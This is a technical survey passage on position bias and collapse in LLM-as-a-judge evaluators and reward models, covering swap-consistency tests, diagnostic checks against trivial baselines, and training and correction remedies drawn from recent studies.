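Their study also includes a judge trained on pairwise preferences, which is rare in this literature. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on human choices, showing it every pair in both orders. Before training, on the unlabelled advertisements, the model matched 66.7 per cent of the human verdicts for the second slot and 12.2 per cent of those for the first. A judge that always answered "second" would have matched 100 and 0 per cent. After training, the figures were 63.3 and 49.6 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 36.5 to 55.8 per cent.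 Since the study randomised the slots, most of the original gap probably came from a preference for the second slot. Training reduced the gap by about three quarters.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues also applied their model, which has a single order term for each judge, to real verdicts. They converted SummEval, a collection of human scores for news summaries, into pairs and showed them to GPT-4o-mini in both orders, with further runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They found systematic order effects. A single order term per judge is convenient for correction, but the reversals Brocai and Becker observed mean that a term estimated on one task may have the wrong sign on another.

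Most test sets mix real differences in quality with pairs that are nearly equal. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, separated these cases by constructing the answers. For each of ten tasks they wrote a checklist of required elements, and an answer's quality was the number of elements it contained. They then made 60 pairs in which both answers contained the same elements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders to three open models, which could declare a tie:

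| Result on 60 pairs of equal quality | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slot in both orders | 58 | 32 | 5 |
| Same answer in both orders | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| Tie in one order only | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Tie in both orders | 0 | 0 | 34 |

The two smaller models named a winner in all but one of their verdicts, so a count of wins and ties would have made them look almost identical. The swap shows that Llama's preferences came almost entirely from the slot. Qwen 14B's came about equally from the slot and from something in the wording that did not count as quality under the checklist.

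The largest model often declared a tie, and Usami and colleagues also tested it with a prompt that demanded ties more strictly. With that prompt, it declared a tie on all 60 pairs in both orders, so its swap consistency on them rose from 57 to 100 per cent. But when one answer had exactly one more element than the other, correct verdicts fell from 94 to 50 per cent, and every lost verdict became a tie. Consistency may therefore improve because an evaluator declares more ties, so a developer should compare the tie rates before and after any change.

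Apart from the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, these are general models prompted to act as judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also tested six specialised judges and found that fine-tuning usually improved consistency. None of these results measures how often training on badly arranged pairs causes a collapse, and 25 or 30 per cent should not be treated as normal for trained evaluators just because good prompted judges score there.

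### The objection from close pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that low swap consistency is often weak evidence of whether a judge is useful. People frequently use pairwise verdicts to rank texts, and a ranking depends mostly on pairs that are far apart in quality, while flips occur mostly on pairs that are close in quality.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If two texts differ in log-strength by Δ, the better one wins with probability σ(Δ) and the worse one with probability σ(−Δ), and the logarithms of these probabilities differ by Δ. For a close pair with Δ = 0.1, the probabilities are 52 and 48 per cent, so either verdict fits the model almost equally well. For a pair with Δ = 3, they are 95 and 5 per cent, so a verdict for the worse text is strong evidence of an error. Swap consistency gives both pairs the same weight.

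Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60 per cent of pairs but erred on different pairs. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on widely separated pairs.

They then tested the six real judges on 200 texts from each collection. "Close" and "far" in this table are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in human ratings, and the last column is the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one:

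| Judge | Texts | Consistency, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | CLEAR | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | CLEAR | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CLEAR | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | CLEAR | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | ASAP 2.0 | 79% | 74% | 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ASAP 2.0 | 73% | 62% | 84% | 0.674 |
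| Gemma-3-4B | ASAP 2.0 | 34% | 19% | 53% | 0.668 |
| Gemma-3-12B | ASAP 2.0 | 84% | 78% | 95% | 0.735 |

On CLEAR, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders on only 22 per cent of pairs, yet it ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 per cent. When a judge sees each pair in both orders, a flip counts as a tie. Each text takes part in many comparisons, so a minority of informative verdicts can still put the texts roughly in order.

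Across all 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on far pairs and 0.245 with consistency on close pairs. The second correlation was not statistically significant. The objection is convincing on this point because anyone who wants a ranking learns more from the far pairs.

The evidence against overall consistency is weaker. Its correlation with ranking quality was 0.559, which was not statistically significant, but 12 data points are too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship. Brocai and Becker acknowledge the limited power and argue that a measure this noisy is still unsuitable for choosing a judge. All of their texts also come from education.

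Flips on close pairs are also hard to treat as expected noise. Random indecision would split them evenly between the slots, but in 10 of the 12 combinations at least 86 per cent of the flips favoured the same slot. Gemma-3-4B's flips favoured the first slot essentially every time. The rankings survived because the experiment ran both orders, which turned the bias into ties. If each pair had appeared in only one order, the bias would have counted as wins for whichever text came first.

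How much close pairs matter also depends on what the evaluator is used for. In reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, the candidates usually come from the same model and differ only slightly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* built its hard set to imitate this situation. An evaluator that is reliable only on far pairs may rank different models well and still give rewards that depend mostly on position during training. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as people use them to compare leading models.

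### Testing pairs with a wide gap

Running the flip test on pairs with an obvious difference in quality can separate collapse from ordinary position bias. A collapsed evaluator outputs "first" however bad the first candidate is, so its consistency stays at zero. An evaluator with ordinary position bias picks the same candidate in both orders whenever the content part of its log-odds is larger than the order part, so its consistency rises as the quality gap widens.

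Llama 3.1 8B, the most position-biased judge in the study by Usami and colleagues, shows how strong position bias differs from collapse. On 60 pairs of equally good answers, its consistency was 3 per cent, and nothing in the results distinguished it from a collapsed evaluator with occasional deviations. When one answer contained one more required element than the other, 61 per cent of its verdicts were correct. It never declared a tie, so it must have been right in both orders on at least 22 per cent of those pairs. When the gap was five elements, the widest tested, all 20 of its verdicts were correct. They cover only ten pairs, but a judge that always picked the first answer would have got ten of the 20 wrong. With all ten pairs consistent, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on its consistency at that gap is 74 per cent.

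Gemma-3-4B's consistency likewise rose from 9 per cent on close pairs to 46 per cent on far ones. If it had ignored a random 78 per cent of its inputs, its consistency would have been about 22 per cent at every gap. The rise indicates that the texts affect its output despite a very large bias, although 46 per cent is still poor. The other five judges all reached at least 84 per cent on far pairs in both collections.

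A partial collapse may affect only certain kinds of input. For example, an evaluator might judge short inputs by their content but answer "first" on every long one. If consistency on wide-gap pairs is neither high nor near zero, splitting the results by length, language and source can help show whether the bias is uniform.

The quality gap between the answers has to be established independently of the evaluator. It can come from human ratings, from using models of very different ability, or from removing required elements from some answers. Usami and colleagues kept their main answers similar in length within each task so that the judges couldn't succeed just by choosing the longer one.

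The evaluator's own confidence can be a badly misleading sign of a wide gap, though using it would take less work. A collapsed evaluator may put 0.99 on "first" for every pair, and a working model's confidence can be almost as uninformative. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers, against two language models on political-science tasks. One task asked which of two European parties was more right-wing. On these 347,801 comparisons, 74 per cent of the probabilities from GPT-6 Luna were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18 per cent for JEV and 16 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. Sorting by Luna's confidence would put most pairs in the "obvious" group, including many to which the other two models gave less extreme probabilities.

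Some of that confidence may depend on order. When Denney and DiGiuseppe compared pairs of survey answers, JEV's probabilities were better calibrated than Luna's when each pair appeared in only one order, but the advantage disappeared after they averaged over both orders. Averaging also makes extreme probabilities less extreme, so position may not fully explain the change.

Twenty wide-gap pairs are enough for a first decision. If none is consistent, the upper bound of 14 per cent on the consistency rate makes ordinary position bias very unlikely, and the developer should look for a fault in the training data or the code. If nearly all are consistent, the evaluator is using the candidates, so there is a preference for statistical correction to recover. The evaluator may still be unreliable on close pairs, so the developer also needs to measure consistency on pairs like those the evaluator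 will judge in use.

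## What the flip test cannot see, and the checks that go with it

A sound evaluator must be antisymmetric, meaning that its preference reverses when the candidates swap places, but antisymmetry is not sufficient. Many useless evaluators also pass the flip test, including ones that call every pair a tie, always prefer the longer answer, or ignore the question. Other checks are needed to catch these faults, and several of them require no extra runs.

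### Why so many evaluators pass

An evaluator that always declares a tie passes the flip test. The test checks for antisymmetry, g(a, b) = −g(b, a), where g is the log-odds in favour of the first slot, and this condition holds if g is zero for every pair.

Every scalar scorer passes too, whatever fixed function r of the question and one answer it uses, because swapping the candidates only changes the sign of the score difference, r(a) − r(b). The function could return 1.3 for every text, the number of times the letter "e" appears, or a random number that the software draws once for each text and stores. All three pass, so a perfect flip-test result is no evidence that a scalar scorer has learned anything.

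A joint comparer can pass the flip test for equally poor reasons. If it always picks the longer answer, or ignores the question and picks the more polished one, the same answer wins in both orders.

Averaging over the two orders makes any comparer pass the flip test. Suppose a comparer gives the first slot log-odds of 2 on every pair, so its swap consistency is 0. The content part is (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so a system that reports only the content part reports a tie on every pair and has a swap consistency of 100 per cent.

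### Counting verdicts and ties

This check reuses the outputs of the flip test. For each order, it counts how often the evaluator answered "first", "second" and "tie", and compares the tie rate with the rate in the human labels for the same pairs. The evaluator fails if nearly all its verdicts are the same, or if it declares far more ties than people did.

It also helps to recompute swap consistency without the pairs that were ties in both orders. If 900 of 1,000 pairs are ties in both orders, 60 have the same winner in both, and 40 are inconsistent, swap consistency is 96 per cent. It drops to 60 per cent on the 100 pairs where the evaluator named a winner at least once.

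Other consistency measures need the same count. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often a judge's verdict stays the same when its instructions are reworded. A judge that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score on this measure too.

Verdict counts can also expose faulty code. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used a language model to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run produced 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect", although the researchers had seen wrong answers in the transcripts. The code that extracted the verdict searched for "CORRECT" first, so it matched the end of "INCORRECT" and recorded those verdicts as "correct". A similar bug in a pairwise evaluator could turn every verdict into a tie, and the flip test would not detect it.

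If the output format doesn't allow ties, verdict counts can't show how often the evaluator was undecided. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues prove this for any data that record only a forced choice. If 60 per cent of verdicts go to one response, the evaluator may have preferred that response 60 per cent of the time, or it may have preferred it 20 per cent of the time, been undecided on the other 80 per cent, and split those evenly. Log-odds close to zero on most pairs would point to the second explanation.

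Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, used verdict counts to check a trained judge. Their judges answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether a chatbot's reply violates any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published model specification. A judge that answers "yes" for one rule alone should also answer "yes" for the whole set, but judges often don't. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, rewarding verdicts on the whole set that matched the untrained model's rule-by-rule verdicts. On held-out conversations, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent.

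If most replies break at least one rule, a judge could reduce its inconsistency this much by always answering "yes". Liao and colleagues therefore counted the trained judge's verdicts and found that it still used all three. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the same method, its inconsistency also fell substantially, which would have looked like success on that measure alone, but it almost always answered "yes" for the whole set.

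"Yes" may usually be the consistent answer, so the counts don't prove that Qwen's training failed. If each of the 57 rules independently had a 5 per cent chance of a "yes", about 95 per cent of replies would get at least one. Comparing Qwen's inconsistency rate with that of a judge that always answers "yes" would show whether Qwen learned more than a fixed answer. These judges assess single replies against rules, so the experiment shows how to use the check but doesn't test a pairwise evaluator.

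### The spread of scores

For a scalar scorer, the equivalent of counting verdicts is counting the distinct scores and measuring how much they vary, both across the dataset and between answers to the same question. The table compares three scorers on three pairs. The first gives every answer 1.3, the second reads only the question, and the third reads the answers.

| | Constant scorer | Question-only scorer | Working scorer |
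|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for pair 1 | 1.3, 1.3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| Scores for pair 2 | 1.3, 1.3 | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.6, 1.1 |
| Scores for pair 3 | 1.3, 1.3 | 3.1, 3.1 | 1.7, −0.2 |
| Swap consistency | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distinct scores | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of all scores | 0 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Average gap within a pair | 0 | 0 | 1.13 |

On pair 1, the constant scorer's log-odds are 1.3 − 1.3 = 0 in both orders, so it passes the flip test. It fails the spread check because its scores have a standard deviation of zero. The question-only scorer also passes the flip test, and its scores vary more than the working scorer's. Only the score gap within a pair reveals the problem, so a developer should always measure the spread among answers to the same question.

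Scores contain numerical noise, so a very small gap between two answers may mean nothing. Scoring the same text several times, in batches of different sizes, shows how large the noise is. In the faulty DeBERTa setup that Interconnects described, a gap of half a point could have been noise alone.

A scorer with few distinct scores can also fail to separate many pairs. *Euston* (2026) tests whether a model can identify the corrupted statement in each of 200 pairs of mathematical statements, and reports how often the model gives the two statements different verdicts. The untrained model did so on 21 per cent of pairs and was right on 40.5 per cent of those. With half credit for ties, it scored 48.0 per cent, which looks like guessing, but most of that score came from ties. After training, the model separated 41 per cent of pairs, was right on 84.1 per cent of those, and scored 64.0 per cent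 overall.

Some uses of a scorer depend on comparisons between questions, which no pairwise test covers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies developers who score a large pool of answers to many questions and keep the best as training data. Adding a constant to every score for one question leaves the comparisons within that question unchanged, but it can change which answers are kept.

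They tested this on six reward models. They subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve separately generated answers to the same question, which left all rankings within a question unchanged. But when they kept the top 30 per cent of the pool, the average human rating of the selected answers fell for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Before the subtraction, the selected answers had averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. A developer who filters data this way should also compare the selected answers with a random selection, because a scorer can rank pairs of answers to the same question well and still select poorly across questions.

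### Identical candidates

One check is to put the same answer in both slots of a joint comparer, which should then output a probability of 50 per cent, or a tie where the format allows one. Because the content is identical, the log-odds measure the order part directly, so one run per text is enough. The evaluator fails the check if it keeps favouring one slot.

If the evaluator can't declare a tie, the developer should use the probability instead of the verdict. An evaluator that gives the first slot a probability of 50.1 per cent will answer "first" every time at temperature zero, even though its bias is negligible.

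Calling two identical answers a tie is only weak evidence that an evaluator is unaffected by order. The judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* always did so, yet most of them strongly favoured one position on ordinary pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that its judges declared a tie on every pair of identical plain texts, but order affected their verdicts when only one candidate displayed something like a citation. A language model may pass this check by recognising that the two texts match, and an evaluator that always declares a tie also passes.

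Pairs of equal quality but different wording, like those Usami and colleagues constructed, are harder to recognise. They can also be used to test for a preference for length or style, provided that order doesn't interfere. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias mitigation and not the 2024 paper of that name by Shi and colleagues, includes pairs that differ only in formatting and should be ties. The version with headings and bullet points always comes first, so an evaluator that always answers "first" would appear to prefer that formatting every time. Showing each pair in both orders would correct the mistake.

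### Pairs with an obvious winner

Pairs with a wide quality gap help distinguish collapse from position bias, and they also expose evaluators that are consistent but useless. To find these evaluators, the developer should measure both-order accuracy instead of swap consistency. A result near zero indicates failure, even if the evaluator is perfectly consistent.

If the losing answer is short and garbled, an evaluator that prefers longer text will pick the winner without judging quality. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewrites answers from 300 preference pairs to separate a preference for length from a judgment of quality. One comparison tests whether a reward model prefers a longer version with the same content, and another tests whether it penalises an off-topic answer even when that answer is longer or more polished.

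For a quick check, a developer could make 20 pairs in which the loser is longer and 20 in which the winner is longer. A working evaluator should get nearly all of them right. If it does well only when the winner is longer, it has probably learned to favor the longer option.

### The same answers under another question

An evaluator that ignores the question may still recognise fluent, well-organised answers and so be accurate on ordinary pairs. It can be exposed with two questions and one good answer to each, by having it compare the same two answers under each question. "Soon, loon" should beat "Paris" when the question asks for rhymes with "moon", and lose when it asks for the capital of France. An evaluator that ignores the question picks the same answer both times, so without ties its accuracy is exactly 50 per cent.

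A scalar scorer can be tested on single answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score each response with its own question, questions from other items, one generic instruction and three paraphrases of its own question. They report the drop under the wrong questions in standard deviations of the original scores. A paraphrase should barely change the score, while a wrong question should clearly lower it. If both change the score by about the same amount, the scorer is probably ignoring the question.

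Some reward models seem to rely little on the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that, for models that score mathematical solutions, removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing steps of the solution. This is suggestive, but a worked solution often makes the problem clear, so an evaluator might give a sensible score without the question. Substituting a wrong question is a stricter test because it conflicts with the answer.

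An evaluator may be able to pass the flip test just by matching topics. It could tell that "Paris" is irrelevant to a question about rhyme without being able to judge rhymes, so some of the mismatched questions should be on the same subject as the answer.

### Simple rules on the same data

An evaluator's accuracy means little until the developer knows what trivial rules would score on the same pairs. The most useful rules to try are "always pick the first answer", "always pick the most common label" and "always pick the longer answer". If the evaluator doesn't clearly beat the best of them, its accuracy isn't evidence that it has learned anything more.

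The earlier version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" was indistinguishable from a perfect one. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version after review and rebuilt the benchmark. It now draws on human votes in which annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70 per cent of usable comparisons, so an evaluator with 70 per cent accuracy on those votes might only be counting words.

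Beating the length rule overall isn't sufficient either. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred response is longer in 58 per cent of pairs, so the length rule scores about 58 per cent. Suppose an evaluator is right on 95 per cent of those pairs and 40 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 72 per cent, 14 points better than the rule, but it does worse than chance when the shorter response is preferred. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups, as that study does, exposes the problem.

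*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studies judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step where the run went wrong. It defines "residual accuracy" as a judge's accuracy on the cases that a simple rule gets wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier that reads one turn at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those were the same. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier got wrong, a residual accuracy of 56.8 per cent, so it was clearly doing something different despite the equal scores.

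Residual accuracy doesn't help when the rule is almost always right. Another benchmark in their study contains 311 runs in which its builders made an agent commit one error. The way they inserted the error caused the agent's written reasoning to stop at the faulty step in 310 of the runs. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning says, was therefore 99.7 per cent accurate.

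Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels and tested them on runs from other tasks. To find out what the models had learned, they then left the error in place and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible text about the task.

| Judge | Accuracy on original runs (%) | Accuracy with reasoning added after the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 48.2 |
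| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, first run | 99.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, first run | 100.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7 | 0.6 |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points when the text was added, so the text itself explains little of the loss. The fine-tuned judges depended on where the reasoning stopped, and their scores of nearly 100 per cent on held-out runs did not reveal this.

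Of the answers that had been at the old stopping point, however, the judges moved at most 8.4 per cent to the new last step. If Xu and Gao had counted only those moves, they might have concluded that the judges didn't use the cue, so the fall in accuracy was the better evidence.

These judges look for a faulty step in a single run, so the experiment doesn't test pairwise evaluators or show how often they learn such shortcuts. But a developer who suspects that a pairwise evaluator relies on length can use the same method, padding the losing answers without improving them and measuring how far the evaluator's accuracy falls.

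## Preventing and repairing the failure

A developer can change the training data, the reward, the architecture, the way the evaluator runs, or the statistics computed from its verdicts. Changes to training can stop an evaluator from ignoring its input. Corrections made after training can only remove the effect of presentation order from its output, and if the output depended on nothing else, no preference remains.

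### Balancing the training data

The easiest precaution is to put the better candidate first in half of the training pairs. A comparer that ignores content then can't get its average loss below 0.693, so any lower loss on new pairs has to come from something in the text, even if only its length.

Shuffling the candidates at random approximately balances the winners between the two slots. With 1,000 pairs, the share of winners in the first slot will usually be within three percentage points of 50 per cent. At 53 per cent, a comparer that learned the dataset perfectly would add only 0.12 to the log-odds of choosing the first slot. With 10,000 pairs, it would usually add less than 0.04. Including every pair in both orders makes the balance exact but doubles the size of the dataset.

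Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *J1*. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, and tested it on JudgeBench and on the part of the PPE benchmark that has objectively correct answers. The table also includes two of their other remedies. The judge in the last row scores each answer separately, so that row reports ties instead of flips.

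| Judge | PPE, both-order accuracy (%) | PPE, flips or ties (%) | JudgeBench, both-order accuracy (%) | JudgeBench, flips or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| One random order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Both orders, reward only if both verdicts are right | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Separate scores | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

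Including both orders did not change the flip rate on PPE. It lowered the rate by about five points on JudgeBench, but that benchmark has only 350 pairs, so five points is about 18 pairs.

Balanced data removes the incentive to favour a slot, but it doesn't require the outputs for a pair's two orders to be consistent. *J4R* points out that the training algorithm treats a pair and its swapped copy as unrelated examples. In one of its experiments, fine-tuning an existing 7-billion-parameter judge on balanced labels, with written judgements from a larger model, lowered swap consistency on JudgeBench from 68.9 to 62.9 per cent.

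More training data may help. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two evaluators called FARE on 2.5 million examples, about a third of them pairwise. Average swap consistency rose from 72.6 to 82.3 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 77.8 to 82.9 per cent for the 20-billion-parameter one. Consistency climbed steadily during training, as it had in an earlier run with a different starting model. But the numbers of examples and updates grew together, so these runs don't show whether longer training on fewer examples would have worked as well.

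The FARE method also shows how filtering can unbalance a balanced dataset. The model writes four judgements for each example, and training keeps one of the correct ones or drops the example if all four are wrong. If a judge is right 99 per cent of the time when the winner is first but only 10 per cent when it is second, training keeps nearly all of the first kind of pair and 34 per cent of the second. The winner then comes first in 74 per cent of the training data. For a judge that always answers "first", the figure is 100 per cent. FARE's consistency rose, so the filtering evidently did no great harm there, but developers who filter this way should count the labels again afterwards.

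Balanced data can also repair a collapsed comparer if the training loss is logarithmic. A comparer that gives "first" a probability of 0.99 on every pair has an average loss of 2.31 on a balanced set. The average push on its log-odds is 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49 per pair, which is strong and consistent, so training should quickly remove the preference for the first slot. The comparer can then start to learn from the content. Reinforcement learning provides no such push when all sampled verdicts agree, so a judge that collapsed under it probably needs a round of supervised training on balanced labels or a return to an earlier checkpoint.

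### Rewarding agreement between the two orders

If the correct answer is equally likely to be in either slot, and the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a judge that ignores content earns one half on average, however often it answers "first". Collapsing to a constant answer therefore neither raises nor lowers that judge's average reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried a stricter rule that gives a reward of 1 only when the judge is right in both orders. Suppose a judge ignores content and answers "first" with probability p. To be right twice, it has to answer "first" in one order and "second" in the other, so its expected reward is:

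p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A judge that drifts towards one slot therefore loses reward, and training pushes it back.

At p = 1 the judge gets zero reward on every pair, so every advantage is zero and training has no signal. Even at p = 0.99, only about one attempt in a hundred gets any reward. The rule removes the incentive to collapse but does not help a judge recover once it has collapsed, so it has to be in place from the start.

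The stricter rule reduced flips on PPE from 36.8 to 28.7 per cent. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got wrong in both rose by 3.3 points. Average accuracy over the two orders hardly changed, at 58.8 per cent with the ordinary reward and 58.3 per cent with the stricter one, so a developer who tested in only one order would see no reason to adopt the rule. Whitehouse and colleagues' main models use both orders with the ordinary reward.

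*J4R* keeps the ordinary reward and changes how it compares outputs. For each pair, the judge writes 32 outputs, 16 in each order. An output's advantage is the sum of two terms, one that compares its reward with the rewards of all 32 outputs and one that compares it with the rewards of the 16 in the same order.

This treats a collapsed judge differently. If the judge answers "first" all 32 times, 16 answers are right and 16 are wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, even though the second term is zero. The collapse is still difficult to escape because the gradient on a verdict's raw score is its advantage multiplied by one minus its probability, which is close to zero when the judge is nearly certain. There are also no "second" verdicts among the outputs for training to reinforce.

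*J4R* compared its method with simpler ones, starting each time from the same 7-billion-parameter judge. It also introduced ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 difficult pairs.

| Training | JudgeBench, both-order accuracy (%) | JudgeBench, swap consistency (%) | ReasoningJudgeBench, both-order accuracy (%) | ReasoningJudgeBench, swap consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
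| Balanced, one order per pair | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Both orders, same training time | 51.1 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 71.6 |
| Both orders, twice the training time | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| Comparison across all 32 only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| Full method | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

The full method clearly performs best, and comparing across orders helps almost not at all without also comparing within each order. But the gain in both-order accuracy comes mostly from greater consistency. Average accuracy over the two orders, which is both-order accuracy plus half the swap error, rose only from 64.7 to 66.3 per cent on JudgeBench and from 53.4 to 54.8 per cent on ReasoningJudgeBench. *J4R* interprets inconsistency as a sign that a judge is guessing. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the harder benchmark, the trained judge may still be guessing on many pairs, even though it now gives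 the same answer in both orders.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) applied a consistency reward to a judge of images and text. The judge describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against the descriptions, evaluates the responses, and scores each from 1 to 10. To test for position bias, the training code swaps the two responses in the input and their names in the reasoning already written. It then deletes the evaluation and scores and has the model write them again. The judge earns one point if its preference reverses, one point for a correct verdict, and up to 0.2 for the right format.

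This takes less computation than writing a new judgement, but it tests only the last two stages. If the model describes whichever response comes first more favourably, the favourable description stays with that response when the code exchanges the names. The new scores may then reverse correctly even though position influenced the original judgement.

The reward also doesn't require the verdicts to be right, so a judge that always prefers the longer response would earn the consistency point every time. Training also skips any pair whose 32 original judgements are all wrong. For a judge that always picks the first response, this removes every pair in which the second response is better, so only swapping the responses in the remaining pairs can reveal the fault.

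Kumar and colleagues report that their judge initially chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced, and that the consistency reward brought the two rates close to equal. Equal rates are weaker evidence than swap consistency, because a judge that favours the first response in some pairs and the second in others can still choose each equally often. The finished judge scored 77.0 per cent on a multimodal benchmark, compared with 58.5 per cent for the model it started from. They report no benchmark score for a version trained without the consistency reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from that reward.

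### Building antisymmetry into the evaluator

Some architectures make order-only output impossible. An early example is PrefNet, the network in *Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data*. It predicts how often listeners will prefer one synthetic recording of a sentence to another.

PrefNet passes each recording through the same encoder and subtracts one result from the other, which gives a difference d. A further network f processes this difference twice, once with each sign:

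P(first better) = σ(f(d) − f(−d))

Swapping the recordings turns d into −d, so the two terms switch places and the log-odds change sign. The probability therefore becomes one minus its old value, whatever f has learned.

In a test on four groups of listening experiments, average accuracy on unseen data was 71.0 per cent with this design and 68.8 per cent without it. Accuracy rose in three groups and fell slightly in the fourth. The gain is modest, and these are small networks from 2022, but the result suggests that the constraint need not reduce accuracy.

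The same idea works for any comparer that outputs a raw score h(a, b) for the first slot. The log-odds become h(a, b) − h(b, a), in training and in use. Anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels, so training can't lower the loss by favouring a slot. If a collapsed comparer has a raw score of 5 for every input, its log-odds are 5 − 5 = 0 and its loss is 0.693. Training still pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, so the comparer can begin to learn from content. The method has to read every pair twice. A comparer that outputs 0.5 for everything also satisfies the constraint, but its loss will visibly stay at 0.693.

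A scalar scorer is simpler and needs to read each candidate only once, but it can't compare candidates directly. Whitehouse and colleagues measured how much this limitation hurts performance. They trained a judge to read a single answer, reason about it and score it from 0 to 10. They rewarded the judge when its scores for a pair of answers ranked them in the same order as the label.

Separate scoring had far higher both-order accuracy than any of the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges. That measure slightly favours the scorer, because it gives no credit for a flip, and the pairwise judges flipped far more often than the scorer tied. With half credit for a flip or a tie, the scorer and the pairwise judge with the stricter reward were almost equal on PPE, at 58.5 and 58.3 per cent, and the scorer led on JudgeBench by 61.7 to 58.5. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge was slightly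 ahead on both benchmarks, by 72.6 to 71.9 on PPE and 70.8 to 68.3 on JudgeBench.

So scoring each answer separately seems to reduce accuracy only a little, at least on these tests, but it may make small differences harder to detect. When Whitehouse and colleagues had a pairwise judge also score each answer, the gap between the better and worse answers' scores was larger than with separate scoring. They attribute this to the judge being given both answers at once.

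### Correcting the output

If retraining isn't possible, a developer can run the evaluator on each pair in both orders and average the log-odds that the same item is better. This cancels the effect of order and leaves the effect of content. It works even if the effect of order differs from pair to pair, because the correction is calculated separately for each pair.

If an evaluator always favours the first slot with the same confidence, the content part of its output is zero, so the corrected output is a tie on every pair. The correction removes the bias, but the evaluator still cannot compare the items.

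Accepting only verdicts that agree in both orders has the same limit. It leaves every pair undecided for the always-first evaluator, and 80 per cent of pairs undecided for one that judges 20 per cent properly and answers "first" on the rest.

Both methods double the number of runs for as long as the evaluator is in use. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that needs extra runs only during setup. The correction is a function, learned without labels, that converts the observed probability of the letter A into a corrected one.

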